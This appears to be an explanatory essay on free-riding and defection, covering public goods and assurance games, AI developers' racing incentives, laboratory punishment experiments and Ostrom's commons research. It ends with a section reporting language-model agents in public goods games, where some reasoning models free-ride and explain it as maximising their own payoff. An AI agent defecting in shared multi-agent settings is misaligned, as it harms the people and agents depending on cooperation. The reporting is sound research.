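# Free-riding and defection in cooperation among AI developers and in decentralised networks

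## Why a shared benefit tempts each party to hold back

The free-rider problem arises when a group benefits from something its members must contribute to, and each member can enjoy the benefit while leaving the others to contribute. The textbook cases are defence, policing and street lighting. AI developers face this problem when all of them would be better off working more slowly and carefully, but each would do better still if its rivals slowed down and it did not. Users of a file-sharing network face it because everyone wants files to download, but uploading them uses bandwidth. David Hume described the problem around 1740, using the example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. Two neighbours will manage it, he argued, but a thousand will not, because each will look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. Much of what theorists have added since can be expressed in a few simple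 games.

### The terms, and three different failures

A public good is something all parties can use whether or not they contributed to it, and one party's use leaves no less for the others. A published method for testing whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon is close to a pure public good, because every developer can apply it without using it up. A benefit is excludable if someone can keep non-contributors from it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined a public good only by how hard it is to exclude people. He added that whether a good is public depends on the group. For example, a parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private one for people who have to buy a seat in the stands.

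Free-riding means taking the benefit of a shared good while contributing little or nothing to it. Defection is the broader term for departing from an agreed or expected cooperative course of action for one's own gain. *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity's 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes contributing by giving up resources from contributing by restraint, as when factories limit pollution. Slowing down AI development is a form of restraint. Cullity also points out that a free-rider problem can exist without free riders, because if nobody contributes, there is no benefit to take.

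The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, applies the idea to the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. He argues that companies that paused would lose out, while those that carried on would get ahead and still share in the benefits of safer AI. He calls AI itself a public good, but developers sell access to their models and can cut customers off, so a lower risk of disaster fits the definition much better.

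People often confuse three failures that need different remedies. A developer that uses its rivals' published safety work and publishes none of its own is failing to contribute. It has broken no promise, so stricter enforcement of other companies' promises will not change its behaviour. A developer that promised certain tests and quietly skips them has broken an agreement, and preventing this depends on whether the others can detect it and how they respond. The third failure is impatience, which means taking a gain now over a larger one later. It can occur with no other party involved, as when people fail to save. Hume blamed impatience for much of people's failure to cooperate. Olson quotes Hume's meadow passage in a footnote but remarks that his own argument is somewhat different. Olson's argument applies even to people who weigh the future correctly.

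### The public goods game

Economists study the incentive with a game. Each player starts with an endowment *e* and chooses how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pot. Player *i* then receives

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m\sum_j c_j$$

where *m* is the marginal per-capita return, the amount a contributor gets back personally from each unit put in. Take four players with 20 tokens each and *m* = 0.4. A token in the pot costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group gains 1.6 and the contributor loses 0.6.

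| What the four players do | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Three contribute, one holds back | 24 | 44 |
| One contributes, three hold back | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Holding back earns a player 12 tokens more than contributing, whatever the others do: 44 against 32 if the other three contribute, and 20 against 8 if they don't. So four players who care only about their own tokens all hold back and end with 20 each, when they could have had 32. People in laboratory experiments usually contribute at least some tokens. This conflict between individual and group interest exists whenever *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1 for *n* players. If *m* is above 1, players gain individually by contributing, and if it is below 1/*n*, contributions reduce the group's total.

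This is a prisoner's dilemma with several players, in which each does best by defecting whatever the others do, yet all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. Real free-rider problems don't always work this way. In the formula, a token returns 0.4 however much is already in the pot, but in other cases the return on a contribution depends on how much others contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a police service. Someone may prefer not to pay for it when millions of other taxpayers do, but may find it well worth joining a neighbourhood patrol if there are no police at all.

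### Repetition, patience and the time it takes to notice

Suppose the same four players now play repeatedly, with no known last round. Each values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff in the current one. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and can also account for the chance that the game ends. All four play a strategy called grim trigger, in which they contribute until anyone defects and then never contribute again.

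Contributing for ever is worth 32/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 44 once and then 20 in every later round, because the others have stopped too. Contributing is at least as good when

$$\frac{32}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 44 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying through by 1 − *δ* gives 32 ≥ 44 − 24*δ*, so cooperation holds if *δ* is at least 0.5. A defector gains 12 tokens today but loses 12 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient player should cooperate.

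That calculation lets the others respond in the very next round. Suppose instead that defection goes unseen for four rounds. The defector now collects 44 four times before the pot empties, and the condition becomes

$$32 \;\ge\; 44\,(1-\delta^4) + 20\,\delta^4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta^4 \ge 0.5, \quad \delta \ge 0.84$$

If defection takes *L* rounds to detect, cooperation requires *δ*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 0.5, so a payoff at the end of the lag must be worth at least half as much as one today. With a lag of twelve rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.94. Short horizons and poor monitoring both favour defection because both reduce *δ*<sup>*L*</sup>, so a group can sustain cooperation under slow detection only if it is patient.

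The folk theorem of repeated games holds, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the theorem to games in which players learn of each other's moves after a random delay or, in one version, sometimes never learn of them. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) similarly extends it to fixed delays and gives an example in which delay shrinks the set of equilibria for a range of discount factors. Players can therefore still cooperate in principle when news is delayed, but they must be more patient. Whether real companies are patient enough is an empirical question.

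The grim trigger also punishes honest players. Once it is triggered, the three honest players lose 12 tokens a round along with the defector, and a single false alarm is enough to trigger it. Milder strategies that forgive an occasional lapse avoid this, but their threat is weaker. Cooperation also breaks down when the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, so nobody has any future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

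AI development may have something like a final round. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, notes that if progress is fast enough, developing AI responsibly may be more like a one-off game than a repeated one. A company that expects a decisive lead within a year has little reason to fear what its rivals will do to it five years from now.

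### When care pays only if the others are careful

In an assurance game each party prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to hold back if the other holds back. Game theorists also call it the Stag Hunt. Take two AI developers who can each be careful or race, with these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Being careful pays | 4 | 0 |
| Racing pays | 3 | 2 |

Racing against a careful rival is worth only 3, perhaps because the racer's own system may fail badly. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Being careful is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least 2/3. The outcome is stable if both developers are careful or if both race. Two developers who would each rather be careful can still end up racing because neither is confident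 enough that the other will be careful.

If the payoff for being careless while the rival is careful rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The condition becomes 4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2, which no probability can satisfy. Reassurance is then useless on its own, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by exploiting it. I think much of the disagreement about whether AI companies could cooperate is about the size of this payoff, fairly clearly in the models, though not always in the debate.

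Recent formal work models AI races as different games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely, so without any risk of disaster there is no dilemma and both should race. But unsafe play builds up a risk for the player who chooses it. When the maximum risk is above about 13%, mutual safety yields the higher total expected payoff, although the unsafe move remains tempting in every round. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries and gives a condition under which the front-runner prefers to pause if its rival pauses too, as in an assurance game. The harm from a catastrophe must exceed a threshold, which rises with the harm from losing the race and falls as the front-runner's lead grows.

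Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the four players with tokens described earlier have *δ* = 0.75, and each chooses between grim trigger and never contributing. If the other three play grim trigger, a player's average payoff over time, with later rounds discounted, is 32 from grim trigger and 26 from never contributing. If the other three never contribute, the averages are 17 and 20. Each player therefore wants to do what the others do. Patience and monitoring have removed the temptation to exploit the others' contributions, but each player still has to trust the others to contribute.

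### Group size

Olson disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. In his test for whether a good will be provided voluntarily, the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, and one member receives a fraction *F* of the group's gain. That member will pay for the good alone if *F* exceeds *C*/*V*. Suppose a shared safety test is worth 100 to an industry and costs 30. Any one of three equal firms would pay the full cost because each gains about 33, but if there are four firms, each gains only 25 and none would pay for it alone.

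Even a group that passes this test provides too little. A member stops contributing when the next unit would cost it more than its own share of the benefit, long before the group as a whole would stop benefiting. The largest member has the most at stake and contributes first, which leaves the smaller ones with more than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The large member cannot easily bargain its way out, because stopping its contributions would hurt it most. Olson expected large groups to provide nothing without coercion or a separate reward for contributors, and he observed that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism.

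The effect of group size depends on what else changes with it. If a good costs the same however many people use it, newcomers take nothing from existing members, and a bigger group is more likely to include someone with enough at stake to pay for it alone. In the token game with 16 players, if *m* is cut to 0.1 so that the pot still multiplies contributions by 1.6, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If *m* stays at 0.4, the required discount factor falls to 0.1, because each player would lose far more if cooperation collapsed. Both figures rest on the assumption that everyone notices a single defector among the 16. Olson thought that nobody would notice in a large group, and that seems to be the stronger part of his argument.

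Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, are few enough to count as a small group. Olson's reasoning suggests they will do some shared safety work, but less than would be best for them as a group, and that the leaders will do more than their share. But they also compete for customers, and Olson observed that firms can welcome each other's help in lobbying for a tariff while wanting each other out of the market.

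### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The token game adds contributions together, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many goods work differently. Some depend on the smallest contribution, as a dyke around an island depends on its lowest stretch, and others depend on the largest.

Pooled reports of AI accidents and near misses are a sum, because each developer's reports add to what all of them know. Keeping a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands is closer to a weakest link. If five companies hold models that could help someone make a pathogen, the public's safety depends mainly on the worst-guarded of the five. A technique that reliably made models honest would be a best shot, since one laboratory's success would benefit everyone who could copy it.

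Suppose instead that each of the four players receives 1.6 times the *smallest* contribution. If all give 20 they still get 32 each, but a lone free-rider now gets only 20, because the pot pays out nothing. A player who expects the others to contribute therefore does better by contributing too, which makes this an assurance game. A player should contribute if the chance that all three others will do so is at least 20/32, or 62.5%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 85% likely to contribute, and with nine others the figure rises to about 95%. Players therefore hold back from weakest-link goods mainly because they doubt that everyone else will contribute, and this doubt grows with the number of parties.

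If everyone instead receives 1.6 times the *largest* contribution, one player who gives 20 ends with 32, and the other three, who give nothing, end with 52 each. Someone should contribute, but each player would prefer that someone else did. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games like this one, and their experiments found this pattern.

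### What makes cooperation between AI developers easier

Askell and colleagues describe how a race could make AI systems less safe. If one company cuts its spending on testing to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues concede may be weak or absent, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Some studies find that this often outweighs the head start.

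They then ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the firm that sells them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 5 against a careful rival and 2 against a racer. Subtracting an expected cost *f* from both payoffs, for lost sales, damages or fines, turns the game into an assurance game when *f* is between 1 and 2. When *f* is above 2, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, so the companies need no agreement or trust.

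In their view, all three pressures may be too weak for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Regulators need technical knowledge that is hard to get, and companies can move abroad. This assessment dates from 2019, when little regulation aimed at AI existed, but only the point about regulation depends much on the date.

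When outside pressure is not enough, five factors make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to the four payoffs in the assurance game above, and changing any one of those payoffs by one point lowers the confidence a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the other will cooperate | *p* itself rises |
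| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Being careful against a racer costs less | 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival gains less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | 2 becomes 1 |

Fines and liability affect the last two rows. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise the payoff from being careful, even for a company that is careful alone. Openness about one's own plans and conduct can increase trust, and when a company visibly trusts its rival more or less, the rival has reason to do the same. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small lead is easy to lose and a little cheating can be enough to gain one.

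The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, sorts the remedies into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the parties, and concludes that no one kind is likely to cover every case. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their two-by-two table does not capture how companies can be careful to varying degrees or neglect safety without deciding to. An agreement to develop AI responsibly may also be too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken it, which would make the detection lag effectively endless.

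## What people do in public goods experiments

Players who care only about their own tokens should give nothing in the four-player token game. When economists run the game for real money, people give much more at first. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) summarises 12 experiments in which giving nothing was always the most profitable choice. In the first rounds, people gave 40% to 60% of their tokens on average. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the rest gave very little.

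The decline in contributions over repeated rounds is hard to explain as people learning that holding back earns them more. The economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions rose again when he restarted the game, and people who had learned the selfish strategy are unlikely to have forgotten it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline instead to the way people respond to each other.

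### Why contributions fall

Many people are conditional cooperators, meaning that they contribute if they expect or see others contributing. This willingness is hard to measure separately from people's beliefs about what their group will do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) separated the two by asking 44 students in Zurich for two decisions in a game they played only once. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table saying what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one member of each group, who contributed the amount their table listed for the average of the other three members' single contributions. Any entry could therefore cost the student real money, and nobody could gain by building a reputation, so a selfish player should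 enter zero in all 21 rows.

Fischbacher and Gächter later repeated the exercise with 140 students and got a similar mix.

| Type | Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 students | Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more when the others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Gives nothing whatever the others do | 30% | 23% |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

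Most of the conditional cooperators tended to give somewhat less than the others' average. In the first study, only 4 of the 22 matched it exactly, and about 12% of the entries in this group's tables were above it. In *Conditional Cooperation: Review and Refinement* (2018), Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed later studies that used the same method and found the same ranking, with conditional cooperators the most common type and free-riders second.

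Slightly selfish matching is enough to bring a group down. In the larger study, the average table came to roughly

$$\text{own contribution} = 0.96 + 0.43 \times \text{others' average}$$

Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat what they did last time. If they start by contributing 8 tokens each, contributions fall to 4.4 each in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and level off at about 1.7. This happens even though the group has no free-riders and nobody has become less willing to cooperate.

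Real contributions fell more slowly. The 140 students also played ten rounds in groups that were reshuffled each time, and before each round they said what they expected the others to give. In updating these expectations, they put a weight of about 0.4 on what the others had just given and nearly 0.6 on their own previous expectation. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who used the students' actual tables and updated their expectations this way, the simulation followed the real decline closely. When they replaced every player with a perfect matcher, contributions stayed level. So free-riders speed up the decline, but contributions would still fall without them.

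The tables are only a rough guide to what any one student gave. The correlation between a student's average contribution in the table and in the ten rounds was about 0.4, and students gave somewhat more in play than their tables implied, especially early on. The account works better for the group than for individuals, and the group's behaviour is mostly what matters for explaining the decline.

### Paying to punish

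If people contribute less because others do, a way to make the others contribute might stop the decline. Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students, who played ten rounds in which they could punish each other and ten in which they could not. The order of the two sets varied between groups. Forty students stayed in the same group of four throughout, while the other 72 moved to a new random group every round. Everyone knew that each set would last exactly ten rounds.

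In the punishment rounds, the players first contributed and then saw what each of the others had given. They could assign each of the others up to ten points, and each point took away 10% of that player's earnings from the round. Giving a player one point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. The computer shuffled the list of players each round, so nobody could track a particular player's record or deliberately punish someone for an earlier round.

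If three players in a group give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing, the free-rider earns 44. If each contributor then spends 1 token on punishment, the free-rider loses 30% and ends with 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. But a selfish contributor would not spend even that one token, because they would earn more by leaving the punishment to the other two. Punishment is therefore also a public good with its own free-rider problem. If everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was, adding the punishment stage would change nothing.

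It changed a great deal, as the average contributions (out of 20) show.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of people gave all 20 of their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. People in these groups were punished 125 times after giving less than 20 tokens, and in 89% of those cases they gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Contributions also jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced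 punishment, before anyone had used it, so at least part of the effect came from the threat.

Higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings, because punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished. In the early rounds, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment earned more from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the tenth. Reshuffled groups with punishment earned more only in the last two rounds.

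### Punishing the people who contribute

Most of the early punishment experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same ten-round games with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in fixed groups of four. Each punishment point now cost 1 token and took 3 from its target. In some cities, people punished those who had matched or exceeded their own contribution about as hard as they punished free-riders. Average contributions in six of the cities show the range.

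| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, the more people punished contributors, the less they contributed when punishment was possible, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In five cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions.

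Revenge explains part of this. Low contributors can guess that whoever punished them probably gave a lot, and in seven cities people who had been heavily punished in one round were clearly more likely to punish contributors in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of contributors in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Each city was represented by one group of students, so this correlation rests on a few data points and is not a ranking of national character. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that giving a group the power to punish will make it cooperate.

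### Whether punishment pays in the long run

Punishment may need more than ten rounds to earn back its cost. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, in groups of three where each token in the pot returned 0.5 to every member. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the University of Nottingham's account of the experiment, the option to punish was mildly harmful over 10 rounds and highly beneficial over 50. Once people believed the threat of punishment, others rarely had to carry it out. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that people tried their luck or punished with impunity in the last round, when there was no next round to worry about.

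Nobody in that experiment could retaliate against a known punisher, but *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) allowed it. Thirty groups of four each played 30 rounds of one of three versions of the game. One version had no punishment, and another had a single anonymous punishment stage. In the third, players kept fixed identification numbers, saw who had punished whom, and could keep punishing until everyone stopped or almost everyone had run out of earnings.

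Both kinds of punishment raised contributions, from 5.2 tokens to 13.5 when punishment was anonymous and 12.6 when retaliation was possible. In the second half of the game, players earned 22.7 tokens a round without punishment and 27.7 with anonymous punishment, but only 24.3 when retaliation was possible, because some groups got into feuds. The difference between 24.3 and 22.7 is not statistically significant. With ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that punishment always leaves players better off given enough time.

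In a much larger experiment, Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand and colleagues varied the rules across several hundred versions of the game with about 7,000 people (*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, 2025). Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a large gain to a large loss. The best predictor of that effect was whether the players could talk to each other.

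### Talking, choosing the rules and expecting to meet again

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner pointed to the importance of talk in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Their players shared a resource, like a fishery, in which each person's extra use lowered the return for everyone, so cooperating meant holding back. When players could neither talk nor fine each other, they overused the resource badly. When they could fine each other but not talk, they were willing to pay to impose fines, but the fines and fees used up most of what the group had gained. Groups did better when they could talk once, even though promises weren't binding, and better still when they could talk repeatedly. The most successful groups discussed the problem and then voted to adopt their own fines. They came close to the best possible yield and seldom needed to fine anyone. But there were only a few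 such groups, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose at the start of each of 30 rounds between a community whose members could punish and reward each other and one without these sanctions. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions at first. Contributions in the sanction-free community then collapsed, and by the end nearly everyone had moved to the community with sanctions and was contributing almost everything they could. Many who had been free-riding began contributing as soon as they moved.

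This result is encouraging, but it depends on each community having its own pot. The benefit was excludable, because people who stayed behind got nothing from the contributions of those who left. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of disaster from AI, so a developer outside a group with strict rules has much less reason to join it.

Expecting to meet again also encourages cooperation, though less automatically than the folk theorem might suggest. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. The chance of another round acts as the discount factor *δ*. People cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, but they often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would be stable once established.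 They cooperate reliably only when cooperating is worth the risk for someone unsure what the others will do.

The token game shows the difference. Suppose a player thinks the other three will either all play grim trigger, with probability *p*, or all contribute nothing. Playing grim trigger is then at least as good as never contributing when

$$p \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

At *δ* = 0.5, the minimum for cooperation, the player has to be certain that the others will cooperate. At 0.6 a confidence of two thirds is enough, at 0.75 one third, and at 0.9 one ninth. Lengthening the future therefore still helps once cooperation is possible, because players can then risk cooperating with people they don't fully trust.

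### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had faced such problems for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that sustained a shared resource with others that failed to. These resources are not public goods in the strict sense, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others, but the users all benefit from each other's restraint.

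In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots, and each boat then moved along one spot a day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. Anyone who took the wrong spot soon met the fisher whose turn it was. Farmers on the irrigation canals around Valencia waited for their water beside the neighbour who was using it, and could see if he took too much. In both places, monitoring took almost no extra effort because people were already in the right place and had a personal interest in watching. Japanese villages instead had guards who patrolled the common forest and could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules.

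Ostrom drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people put in bears some relation to what they take out.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
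6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. Where the system is large, smaller bodies work inside bigger ones.

The fifth principle is much milder than the grim trigger. An offender who receives a small first penalty learns that someone has noticed, and the penalty does little damage if the accusation is wrong. Ostrom derived the principles from known successes and failures, so her cases can't prove that the principles caused the successes. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás checked the principles against about 90 later studies and found them broadly well supported.

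The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, argued that laboratory punishment is a poor match for how people sustain cooperation outside the lab. He accepted that the experiments show people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the option, but argued that they do not show that this is what sustains cooperation elsewhere. In the anthropological record he found few cases of individuals punishing a free-rider on their own at serious loss to themselves. Small societies mostly use gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which demand little of each person, and their members tend to act together when they punish more harshly.

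One reply is that punishment is rarely seen when the threat of it works, as in the 50-round games. *An Evolutionary Perspective on the Long-Term Efficiency of Costly Punishment* (2012) draws on fieldwork with hunter-gatherers and on shared resources to argue that lasting partnerships with a threat of punishment should do better than those without one. But fear of retaliation can also make punishment rare. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a field experiment in which it kept people from confronting strangers who broke a social norm. Rarity alone therefore doesn't show whether the threat of punishment sustains cooperation. Guala's better evidence is the form that sanctions take where they exist. Ostrom's cases largely support him, since her communities relied on guards, agreed fines and neighbours who were watching anyway. People's readiness to punish probably helps such arrangements start and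 keep their support, but it is a poor substitute for them.

### From students to companies

Participants in the Zurich experiments took home about $20 to $32. An AI developer that holds back a model may give up many millions of dollars, and the people who decide have to answer to investors. Some of the punishment in the laboratory also looks emotional. Sefton noted that people punished free-riders even in the last round, when it could not benefit them. Executives get angry too, but a board is likely to ask what the company would gain from punishing a free-rider.

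Participants in the punishment games also had unusually good information. They learned exactly what everyone else had given, within moments and at no cost. Nobody can observe a rival laboratory's safety spending in the same way, or tell how carefully it ran its tests.

Competition changes the motive for punishing. In the token game, a punisher earns nothing by taking 3 tokens from someone else, but a company that damages a rival's reputation may win its customers. That possible gain makes sanctions cheaper to impose. It also gives companies a reason to attack a careful rival, and gives any company under attack an excuse to dismiss the accusation as self-serving. Companies also usually know who is criticising them, so the experiment with open retaliation models their position more closely than the anonymous ones do.

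Finally, every player in the standard game starts each round with 20 tokens, whatever happened in the last one. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters whose punishments reduce the group's catch the next day, leaving them weaker for the hunt after that. They suggest that these effects could wipe out the long-run gains from punishment, particularly as most punishment happens early. AI companies are more like the hunters than the players in the standard game, because this year's revenue pays for next year's computing power.

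## What language-model agents do in the same games

Researchers now run these games with language models in place of students. People increasingly use these models as agents to negotiate, buy things and share computing resources, so the way the models play could affect real outcomes. The experiments are also cheap, and researchers can repeat a game with one rule changed. The results are hard to interpret, though, because a model has no money at stake and its training data probably includes descriptions of the game.

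### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a separate program runs the game. Each round, the program sends every agent a prompt with the rules and a record of earlier rounds, takes the number in each reply as that agent's contribution, calculates the payoffs and adds them to the record. The players are often copies of one model answering separate prompts.

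*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) prints a typical prompt. Each of ten agents can put 0 to 20 tokens in a pot, which the program multiplies by five and shares equally, so each token contributed returns 0.5 to its contributor. The agent must reply with a whole number and a reason of at most 12 words. The prompt includes the fact that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high than when everyone keeps their tokens, but not that each agent earns more by keeping its own. Although an agent can work that out from the payoff formula, the wording favours cooperation.

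Some prompts give an agent the full history of the game, and others give only the last few rounds. This choice may affect cooperation, since *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to weaker cooperative intent. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents contribute a share of their accumulated wealth, so early gains and losses carry forward, as they do for companies.

### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

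*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which people chose each round between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. After choosing a group, each agent received 20 tokens, and the program multiplied the group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them among its members. When all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

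Agents in the group with sanctions then saw what the other members had given and could spend up to 20 extra tokens punishing or rewarding them. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, and each token spent on reward added 1. Agents in the other group kept their extra 20. An agent therefore earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt set no goal, and the program reshuffled the agents' numbers each round so that no agent could build a reputation.

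The comparison was between four conventional models and several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less | Choices of the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
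| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns of contribution over time. The conventional models, at the top of the table, reached high contributions and sustained them. o1-mini's contributions fell until they collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about half its tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini alternated between cooperating and holding back.

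The conventional models contributed more, but the claim that reasoning models become free-riders depends heavily on o1-mini. o1-preview was the only other model that held back in more than half its decisions, and it played only one run. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high setting also had only one run.

In that run, contributions of 12.6 should have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Under the payoff rules, only punishment can have destroyed the missing tokens. Every model still rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the people in the original experiment mostly punished. Rewards in this game only move tokens from one agent to another, so they can't directly raise the group's total.

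In the group without sanctions, o1-mini explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama wrote that it contributed to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, each token Llama contributed reduced its own payoff by 0.77 on balance, unless the contribution brought rewards, which Llama also mentioned. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from a mistake about the payoffs.

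Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all the stated reasons into categories. Models cited free-riding in 28.3% of contribution decisions in the declining groups, compared with 0.1% in the cooperative groups. But they cited maximising payoffs more often in the cooperative groups, in 84.5% of contribution decisions compared with 50.7% in the declining groups. Judging by these reasons, both kinds of group cared about payoffs and differed more in how they thought payoffs came about. However, the reasons the models gave may not be what produced their choices.

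### Fisheries and inherited strategies

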